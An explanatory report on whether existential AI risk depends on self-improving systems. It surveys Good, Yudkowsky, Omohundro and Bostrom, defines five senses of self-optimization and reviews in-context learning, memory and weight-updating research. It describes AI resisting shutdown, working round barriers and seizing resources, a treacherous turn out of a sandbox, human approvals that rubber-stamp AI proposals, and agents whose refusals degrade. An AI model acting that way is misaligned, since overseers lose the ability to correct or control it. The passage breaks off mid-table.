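# Do apocalyptic AI risks require self-optimizing systems? The claim, the evidence from deployed models, and what follows for regulation

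## The claim and where it comes from

Some researchers and policy scholars hold that artificial intelligence could end humanity, or take away its control over the future, only if it could learn and improve itself. The University of Bath (2024) announced that ChatGPT and other large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a Bath computer scientist and co-author of the study behind the announcement, said it would be premature to enact regulations because of such a threat. He and his co-author Iryna Gurevych, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, acknowledged that the models could still cause lesser harms, including fraud and fake news.

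This claim, which this report calls "the restriction", is that only self-optimizing systems, meaning systems that change themselves to perform better, pose apocalyptic risks. It implies that the models now in use do not pose such risks.

### Models, weights and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its response to any input depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The developer has the model predict the next word across huge quantities of text, compares its predictions with the actual words, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the developer wants. Eventually the developer stops training and stores the weights.

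Deployment is the actual use of a model, whether by the public or only inside the company that made it (internal deployment). A model whose weights stay the same during deployment, as they ordinarily do, is a fixed-weight model. A chatbot of this kind has the same weights after answering a million people as it had before.

Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before the model proposes the next action. The Bath announcement was about learning, which is separate from acting. An agent can take hundreds of steps without any change to its weights, so it can do a lot without learning anything that lasts.

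### Apocalypse and catastrophe, accident and malevolence

The phrase "existential threat" has a technical origin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could ruin for good most of its chances of a desirable future. Scholars agree that extinction counts, but agree on little else. According to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021), some would add the collapse of civilisation, and others suffering on an astronomical scale. A workable compromise is to define "apocalyptic outcome" as human extinction, or a permanent and general loss of human control over the future.

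A catastrophe causes mass death or vast damage, but humanity could recover from it. Existing nuclear arsenals, for example, could cause unprecedented death tolls, yet Vold and Harris report that experts assign a relatively low probability to human extinction from nuclear war. This is partly because extinction would have to come indirectly, through uninhabitable land and a shortage of essentials over many years. AI might well contribute to such a catastrophe. An essay in Noema describes how unexpected behaviour by AI built into autonomous nuclear strike technology could kill millions, and adds that flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause this. A defender of the restriction can accept these points, because the restriction applies only to apocalyptic risks.

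An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Malevolence is harm intended either by a person who uses AI or by the AI itself. Most of the worry in the older literature was about accidents, although popular accounts focus on hostile machines. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. It feared instead that an indifferent AI might divert scarce resources that humans need to survive. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue something other than what its developers or users wanted, but it would bear no one ill will.

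### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism on which much later writing relied. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough at design could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

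In 1965 Good sharpened the idea by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition reproduced in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than people do, and its cleverer successor could design a better one still. Good was hopeful about this. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

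Good's argument starts with a machine already above the human level, which someone would first have to build. Yudkowsky proposed starting lower, with what he called a seed AI. The web forum LessWrong's *Seed AI* page defines this as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, progressing from a modest beginning to human ability and perhaps beyond it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes seed AI from earlier runaway processes by dividing each process into an improver and the content base it works on. In human culture, the improver is the brain, which has stayed roughly constant while the stock of knowledge grows and makes further knowledge easier to acquire. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In a seed AI, the improver also improves, because a better algorithm makes the system better at finding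 algorithms. He called this strong self-improvement and saw no analogue for it in nature. But he expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, and he warned against relying on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

A machine that could improve itself would not necessarily do so. To explain why it would, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems have drives, which *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Making its algorithms more efficient would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to do so. If its builders bar it from its own code, it will treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building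 a second agent to do the forbidden computation. The same reasoning leads to other drives. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More energy and matter would let it play more chess, so it will try to get them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

The last two inferences require a system with a goal, enough foresight to see that a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and enough power to resist, but they do not require self-improvement. Self-improvement does have a supporting role in Omohundro's argument, because he expected it to remove a system's inconsistencies until the system behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. But a chess robot that could never change its own code would still have a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If anything, the drive to self-improve is more doubtful than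 the drive to avoid shutdown. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs able to improve themselves would probably avoid doing so.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, joined these strands into a single argument and asked how people might set the starting conditions of a seed AI to survive the explosion. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines researchers who test a seed AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The AI's behavior improves as its intelligence grows, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it begins to remake the world by its own criteria. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Here too the danger lies in the system's strength and goals. The system in the story is a seed AI, but the turn would work the same way if its makers had trained it to that strength themselves.

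Vold and Harris set out the whole argument in four premises. The first is that it is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence. The second is that people may be unable to control such a system. The third is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. The fourth is that almost any intelligent system will converge on certain subgoals, some of them hostile to human interests. An intelligence explosion supports the first premise by explaining how a machine could gain so large a lead. Self-improvement is also one of the subgoals in the fourth, which is a reason to expect that the explosion would start. The second and third premises do not rely on self-improvement.

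Writers understandably still put self-improvement at the centre, because it would provide a route from the harmless programs of 1965 or 2002 to a superhuman mind, which no one knew how to write by hand. Vold and Harris note that some writers have more recently argued for other pathways to a decisive advantage. By then, the intelligence explosion had become the popular version of the concern. Stephen Hawking, in a warning that Reuters Events quotes, said that AI would take off on its own and "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate".

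### The argument turned round

Sceptics accepted this picture of the risk and attacked its most speculative part. According to a summary of Winfield's *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014), doomsayers are wrong to believe that machines will become ever more clever until they reach a singularity. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) argued on technical grounds that the algorithms of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, do not work in the self-improvement loop that Good had conceived, and that progress in the field had come in irregular spurts. The picture still appears in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which criticises a proposed treaty against superintelligence and describes the feared event as AI systems escaping control and reprogramming themselves with goals of their own. The policy scholar Milton Mueller, quoted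 in Neuroscience News, is reassured by the idea that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Vold and Harris cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity", and the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out that a system might lack the resources for upgrades or gain too little from each one to justify it. But these doubts alone don't show that apocalyptic risks are restricted to self-optimizing systems, because Good and Bostrom's argument that self-improvement could lead to disaster does not imply that disaster requires self-improvement.

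A sceptic who rejects the intelligence explosion could leave the burden of proof with those who expect an apocalypse if they had no other reason to expect one. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) offers several. Viktoriya Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, complained that critics kept "rounding down" AI safety to worries about the explosion, and wrote that she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if she knew an explosion to be impossible. Her reasons included Omohundro's drives, the difficulty of containing a system that can copy itself across the internet, and the pressure on companies and governments to keep building stronger systems with or without the machines' help. She also described an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, was supposed to design an oscillator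 but instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up the required signal from neighbouring computers.

Her list shows that the explosion was not the only argument. It is weaker evidence that present models are dangerous, because every item concerns a general AI that did not exist in 2015. Tayyar Madabushi's case does not rest on the explosion either. He argues that a model that cannot acquire new skills remains predictable and controllable, and this argument for safety depends on the evidence about such models.

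### Three theses in one

The restriction contains three claims. The necessity thesis is that an apocalyptic outcome from AI requires a self-optimizing system. The fixity thesis is that today's deployed models do not optimize themselves. The exemption thesis is that rules aimed at apocalyptic risk should therefore exempt those models.

Oxygen is a necessary condition for a kitchen fire, because nothing in the kitchen can burn without it. An unattended pan of hot oil is a contributing cause. It makes a fire much more likely, but bad wiring can also start one, so a landlord who bans frying still needs to have the wiring inspected. The restriction depends on self-optimization being necessary for apocalyptic risk, as oxygen is for fire. If self-optimization is only a contributing cause, its absence from a model lowers the risk, possibly by a lot, but leaves the other routes open.

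Someone can accept one of these theses without accepting the others. A reader of Krakovna might accept fixity but reject necessity, thinking that an AI could be strong enough to escape control without ever altering itself. Someone else might accept necessity but reject fixity because deployed models already change in ways that matter, which would place those models among the systems that could pose apocalyptic risks. Even someone who accepts both need not accept exemption. If deployed models help to build self-optimizing ones, or if a legislature needs years to write a rule and models could start optimizing themselves sooner, there is a case for covering deployed models before they become self-optimizing. Exemption could also be justified even if necessity is false, for example if the remaining risk were so small that rules against it would do more harm than good.

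"Self-optimizing" must also mean the same thing in necessity and fixity for anything to follow from the two together. Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites its own source code and gets better at doing so. The Bath announcement concerned a much more modest ability, picking up a new skill without explicit instruction. A system might easily have the modest ability and lack the other, and evidence that a model lacks one does not settle whether it has the other.

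## Five things "self-optimizing" can mean

Researchers apply words such as "adaptive" and "self-improving" to abilities that have little in common. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, reserves "adaptive" for systems that perform well on many kinds of task without a person tuning any settings, and concedes that no such system exists yet. In looser usage, a film service that learns its customers' tastes is adaptive. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that bootstraps itself.

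Any useful sense of "self-optimizing" has to involve improvement as well as change, and improvement requires a measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as self-improving when it helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, according to an evaluator such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. Without a reliable evaluator, a system can change a great deal and get worse. The survey cites research which found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse.

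### The five senses

Session adaptation is the weakest of the five. A system adapts within a session when material from the session, such as a worked example, a user's correction or an error message, helps it do better later in that session. Only the text in the model's input changes, while the weights and surrounding software stay fixed. The user largely determines that text, although an agent also adds the results of its actions. The adaptation is lost when the session closes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between improvement from a change in a model's state and improvement from extra computation, such as generating many answers and keeping the most common one. Extra computation of this kind has no effect on the next question, so it doesn't qualify even as session adaptation.

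A system has lasting memory if it saves notes or skills from one session and loads them in later ones. A skill might be a procedure or a piece of code that worked. These are stored outside the model, and its weights stay fixed. A user may decide what to store by asking a chatbot to remember something, the developer may write rules for it, or the model may decide for itself if it has a note-taking tool. Deleting an entry undoes the change, if someone can find the right entry among what may be thousands.

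In weight updating, the system changes its own weights during use in response to what it encounters. An update may change a few small components or the entire model. The designers choose the update rule in advance. The rule and its objective stay fixed, and no one approves each update. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "continuous learning" for training during operation. It notes that two systems of the same type would come to behave differently in different environments, and that learning new patterns can suddenly erase old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An operator who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore it. Removing a single unwanted lesson is much harder, because one update can slightly alter a vast number of weights.

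Self-rewriting means that a system edits its own program or the software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call the harness. The harness includes the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the memory and the rule for when to stop. Since it consists of text and code, an agent can edit it with the same tools it uses on any other code, and the weights can stay fixed. The system proposes the edit, but a human reviewer or an automatic test can decide whether to accept it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code once it has formally proved that the rewrite is beneficial. People can undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the file, unless the system has also rewritten the means of restoring it.

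Successor-building means that a system helps design and train the model that will replace it. The existing model need not change, so a fixed-weight model can be self-optimizing in this sense, although the improvement occurs across successive models. The developer's staff, the AI, or both may make the decisions. A company can withdraw a bad successor while it controls every copy, but it can't easily take back the research methods discovered while building it.

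The five senses are ordered from changes in a model's input to changes in its replacement, not by how long a change lasts. Chen and colleagues note that weight updates made for a particular session or query may last only that long, whereas changes to a harness or a set of skills can accumulate indefinitely. A system also doesn't have to meet the earlier senses to meet a later one. For example, a model can help build its successor without keeping any memory of it.

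### Getting better at getting better

A program can improve itself without getting better at improving itself. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* illustrates this with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If programmers run the compiler on its own source code, they get a faster compiler that produces the same output, so compiling it again makes it no faster.

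Yudkowsky then considers a more favourable case, in which the compiler never has time to find every possible speedup, so a faster compiler finds more of them. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster, and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching it can do. In the second round it can search 1.2 times as much, so the total gain becomes 0.2 × 1.2, or 24%. The third round brings it to 0.2 × 1.24, or 24.8%. The total gain *g* settles at 25%, where *g* = 0.2(1 + *g*), because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. For the process to run away, each round would have to add at least as much as the previous one.

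Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to get better at improving itself, which the compiler barely does. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns this difference into a test for robots. Researchers train the same starting learner twice with matched resources, once using the old training procedure and once using the new one. If the new procedure produces a better robot, the procedure has improved. A robot can perform better than it did last month without any improvement in the procedure, and most talk of self-optimization in deployed products is about this kind of gain in performance.

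### Weak and strong recursion

Successor-building covers a wide range of cases. In November 2026, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed dividing it into weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, railways carried the materials for laying more track, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously. Ball believes this has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because each generation passes on more knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them.

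Ball applied the distinction to a report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks much faster than before. Ball suspected that human researchers usually specified these tasks, in pursuit of objectives set by human managers, so he took the report as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's findings in similar terms. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, but METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

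Weak recursion could still be dangerous. Ball expects that it could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and that this could significantly raise the risks in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. He calls it weak because humans direct it. Yudkowsky also used "weak" and "strong", but his distinction was whether the improver itself improves. In a laboratory, the improver is the staff together with their AI tools, and the tools get better with each generation. A laboratory can therefore fit Ball's description of weak recursion while having some of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement.

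In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer defines recursive self-improvement as a chain in which one AI system designs and builds a better one, which then does the same, and so on. This definition does not specify what people may contribute. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but first had to clarify what the term meant. Conitzer asks whether it covers AI that speeds up most of the work while people still do some steps, which he observes already seems to be happening. He also asks whether it covers AI that does everything while people only supply more hardware or approve its proposals.

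The approval case is hard to place in Ball's division. It looks like weak recursion because people formally make the decision, but they may no longer understand the proposals and may approve them because the AI argues that they are safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who learns that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk, and he doubts that the judge would ever overrule it. Ball is concerned with practical control, so an approval that nobody could realistically withhold belongs with strong recursion. The boundary between the two kinds therefore depends on how well the people in charge understand the work, which is much harder to establish than whether they formally approved it.

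Conitzer's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires the new system to be better than the old one. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It carried out the whole process without further instructions. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far less capable than the AI that built it, so by his definition this was AI creating AI but not recursive self-improvement.

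Other writers had made a similar distinction before Ball. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects sixty years of usage. It includes a June 2026 newsletter in which Anthropic's Jack Clark separated a "maximalist" version, where an AI autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, where laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as self-improvement, while others require full autonomy.

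*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that stating how much people are involved, and at which points, is a better way to make such claims precise. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) offer a simple way to identify those points in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop. They separate the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting surprising results and allocating computing power. An AI could take over nearly all the engineering while people still decided what to build.

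Another decision is what counts as "better". Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, points out in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that people might ask each new AI to refine that definition, and that descendants a few generations later could then be quite different from the original. Chen and colleagues consider the most important divide in the field to be between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern the bounded kind, with people auditing the outcomes, but they caution that outsiders know about companies' most advanced work only from what the companies publish.

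### Products of optimization and pursuers of goals

Training optimizes a model, but that does not make the model self-optimizing. An engineer can use a computer to find the best shape for an aircraft wing, and the wing will not keep changing shape in flight. The term "self-learning" encourages people to confuse the two. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that it can mean finding patterns in training data without human supervision, which a system may do entirely before its release.

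Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that even "frozen" systems, whose training has ended, can be unpredictable, for instance when their training data represented some situations poorly. In some designs, the output also depends on a changing internal state, so the same input can produce different outputs. This matters for Tayyar Madabushi's argument that a model is predictable and controllable because it can't acquire new skills.

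A system can also pursue a goal without changing itself. A chess program with fixed code and weights can search for moves that improve its position. A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass may try one repair after another until the test succeeds. Both optimize something outside themselves. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off relied on this kind of goal pursuit. Evidence that a model never changes itself is therefore not evidence that it has no goals.

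### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of system in their usual form.

| System | What changes | Who decides on the change | Can people undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter retrained daily | Its weights, once a day | Engineers, who set up the retraining | Yes, by restoring yesterday's version | None of the five for the filter alone; weight updating for the filter and its retraining pipeline together |
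| Recommender system | User profiles, and in some designs the weights | The company sets the objective; users' clicks drive the updates | The profile and weights, yes; the effects on users, often not | Lasting memory, sometimes weight updating |
| Chatbot with memory | Stored notes about the user | The user, the developer's rules or the model | Yes, by deleting the notes | Session adaptation and lasting memory |
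| Fixed-weight coding agent | Its input, and whatever code it may edit | The user who sets the task, and the agent step by step | Usually, by restoring earlier files | Session adaptation; more if the code is its own harness or its successor's |
| Laboratory whose model writes most of its code under human direction | The next model | Mostly the laboratory's staff | Yes, while the laboratory controls every copy | Successor-building by weak recursion |

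The spam filter is hard to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the system. Niu and colleagues would treat its daily retraining as ordinary training, because the filter in use improves only through a separate process. But a regulator who looked at the whole service would see software whose weights change every day in response to new mail. A company could switch between these descriptions without changing its code. A filter that adjusted its weights each time a user marked a message as spam would meet the definition of weight updating under either description.

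The company decides what counts as "better" for the recommender. If it rewards the system for keeping people watching, the system counts as improving when people watch more, whether or not they are glad afterwards. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that developers widely use this kind of learning where a system has to adapt to each user's profile.

The coding agent is the most awkward case for the restriction. Its owner can set it to work on an accounting program, on its own harness, or on the software that will train the next model. With the same weights, it would count as only session adaptation in the first job, as self-rewriting in the second, and as successor-building in the third. Its classification depends on its task and permissions as well as its design, so an inspector could not determine it from the weights alone.

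Large AI companies already resemble the laboratory in the last row. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, but no AI can yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. All three judgments rely on what companies have disclosed or shown to outsiders, so they could become outdated before the public finds out.

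### Choosing a sense before judging the restriction

Whether the necessity and fixity theses are true depends on the sense of "self-optimizing." If it means session adaptation, necessity is quite plausible, because an AI that could not respond to what it discovered along the way would struggle to take control from people trying to stop it. But fixity is false, since ordinary chatbots already adapt within a session. If it means strong recursion, fixity fits everything companies have disclosed, but necessity becomes the bold claim that no AI built under human direction, however capable, could ever cause an apocalyptic outcome. Krakovna denied this in 2015.

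If "self-optimizing" means weak recursion, fixity already fails for the models that large companies use internally. A defender of the restriction therefore has to choose one sense and show that both theses hold in it. If they argued for necessity using session adaptation and for fixity using strong recursion, both premises would be plausible, but the conclusion wouldn't follow because the premises use the term in different senses.

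Adaptation alone is clearly not sufficient for an apocalypse. People have used spam filters and recommenders that learn from new data for years, and nobody seriously expects a spam filter to cause one. Self-rewriting also has a long and harmless history. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb and had rules for changing its rules, including the ones that did the changing. *Recursion, Magic* recounts that it became champion of a war game about space fleets without having fought a human before, and that Lenat also applied it to computer chip design. It was confined to a few narrow fields and had no means of acting on the world outside them. These systems show that the danger depends heavily on what a system can do and what it has access to. They don't refute the necessity thesis, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

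## How far deployed models change while in use

A model can change while in use through session adaptation, lasting memory or weight updating. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, divides learning after release into nearly the same three kinds. It reports that products widely use the first two, but that changing a model's weights in response to its experience after release is still a subject of research. The fixity thesis, that deployed models do not optimize themselves, is therefore false in the two weaker senses and may be true in the third. The more a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, the less reassuring the thesis is.

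### Learning from the prompt

A user can teach a language model a task by giving it examples. If the prompt lists a few complaints from a company's customers and the department that handled each one, the model will usually pick the right department for the next complaint, even though its developer never trained it on that company's data. Researchers call this form of session adaptation "in-context learning".

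Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. In each layer, attention lets every word draw on the words before it. Training normally adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. However, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that attention can give the same answer as a step of gradient descent without changing any weights.

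Suppose the prompt contains two examples of the rule "double the number", 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the answer to 3. A program that learned by gradient descent might start with the model *y* = *wx* and set *w* to 0. Its error is *L*(*w*) = ¼[(*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 4)²], which is half the average squared mistake. At *w* = 0 the slope is ½[(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5. With a step size of 0.2, *w* rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the program predicts 1 × 3 = 3. A second step raises *w* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

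An attention layer can get the same 3 without storing or changing a *w*. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and uses these products to weight the examples' answers: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. It then multiplies the total by 0.1, the step size divided by the number of examples, and gets 3. A second layer can do the equivalent of a second step. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like this one, they got either the weights they had worked out by hand or a model that made very similar predictions.

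It's doubtful that ordinary language models work this way. The construction uses a simplified form of attention, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea on LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The order of examples in a prompt affects in-context learning, but it doesn't affect plain gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples before each step. Shen and colleagues gave the model eight examples in ten different orders and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to the order. They also pointed out that some of the hand-built weight matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMa's have a far smaller share of zeros. *High-Dimensional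 Statistics* (2026) still describes the idea that each layer carries out one step of gradient descent as a debated hypothesis.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker result that applies much more widely. In a transformer layer, a prompt has exactly the same effect on the output as a particular change to the feed-forward weights would have without the prompt. To illustrate with single numbers, suppose a feed-forward weight is 3, and attention passes it the value 2 without the prompt and 4 with it. With the prompt, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the prompt, a weight of 6 would give the same result, because 6 × 2 = 12, so the prompt is equivalent to adding 3 to the weight. For another word, attention might pass on 4 without the prompt and 5 with it. The result with the prompt would then be 3 × 5 = 15, and the matching weight would be 3.75, because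 3.75 × 4 = 15. The equivalent change, or patch, is therefore different for each word.

Dherin and colleagues describe this change as a different calculation that would have had the same output, not one that any computer performs. They show that it amounts to one real step of gradient descent in a simplified linear case like the one above. But they caution that, in general, the resemblance to gradient descent means little by itself, since one can describe any series of additions to a weight as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error.

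The result about patches carries over to real language models, unlike the result about gradient descent. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to current designs and tested it on models from the Gemma and Falcon families. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot, then had a patched copy write the forecast without a prompt. The copy's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but the researchers had to recompute the patch for every word.

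Fixed weights are a poor guide to behaviour, because a prompt makes a model behave as one with different weights would behave unprompted. But the change in behaviour lasts only as long as the prompt does, and it depends on weights the developer set in training. It may also make the model worse. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, current models already lose ability over long sessions, and their safeguards can weaken.

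### Notes, records and saved skills

Saved notes affect the model the same way a prompt does. When a request comes in, the surrounding program searches its store for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. A note that a user is vegetarian changes next week's recipes for the same reason that typing "I am vegetarian" would, because the model receives different input.

The store can also hold documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program searches a collection such as a company's manuals and gives the model the passages that match the question. Editing the manuals therefore changes the answers without changing the model. A skill saved as a script can affect the world more directly than a note, because the agent can run it again without reconsidering whether each step is sensible.

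Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such a system by its state, which includes everything it carries over from earlier exchanges. Its answer depends on both the question and the state, which never changes in a frozen system. Once a system has memory, the same question can get different answers on Monday and Friday, and two copies with identical weights can come to behave differently because they have served different users. What the system does also affects what happens to it next, and so what it stores, which creates a feedback loop.

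In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, sharply distinguishes memory from learning that changes a model's weights. He does so because nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### Updating the weights

Test-time training is a modest form of weight updating. The system runs some gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, then answers with the altered weights. If a visual puzzle comes with only a few examples, the system can make more by rotating and flipping them. The change is temporary, so the next task can start from the original weights.

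*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method meant to make lasting changes to a model by training it to write its own training material. The model first reads a passage and lists some of its implications. A program then trains the model on that list. The researchers test the model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. If the list helped, they train the model to write more lists like it. SEAL therefore has an inner loop that changes what the model knows and an outer loop that makes it better at choosing what to train on.

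In the main test of SEAL, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Its own list of implications raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second test, on abstract puzzles, an even smaller model scored 0% with examples in the prompt, 72.5% with SEAL, and 100% with settings that people had designed by hand. The puzzle result deserves less weight because the researchers used only eight evaluation puzzles and chose ones that the model could solve with the right training.

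SEAL's outer loop improves the model's ability to improve itself, which Yudkowsky considered the mark of strong self-improvement. Its gains soon levelled off, as his compiler's did. People supplied the passages, questions and correct answers. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, but that both studies let it choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

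Companies do not appear to have released leading chatbots that keep learning during use. Barez noted in January 2026, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that deployed models such as Claude and GPT-4 do not learn from their conversations. Their developers may collect feedback, train a new version, test it and then release it. He thought continual learning at scale was still quite far off for the most advanced models, but complained that companies reveal little about how often they update them. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who consulted company pages as late as May 2026, also classify weight changes after release as research.

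A chatbot that its developer retrains every week on users' ratings would be a borderline case, like the spam filter retrained daily. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases as continual learning because someone has to decide on each one. Whoever decides may still not foresee the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

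So the leading language models are fixed in the third sense, as far as outsiders can tell, but recommender systems that update their weights during use already are not.

### When agents change for the worse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves can become less safe without anyone attacking them. They called this misevolution and looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

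To test memory, they had an agent work on software repairs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. To test workflow, they had a program spend 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise an agent's coding work, and made the same kind of harmful requests before and after the search. Finally, they added an instruction to each changed agent, telling the first to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

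| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
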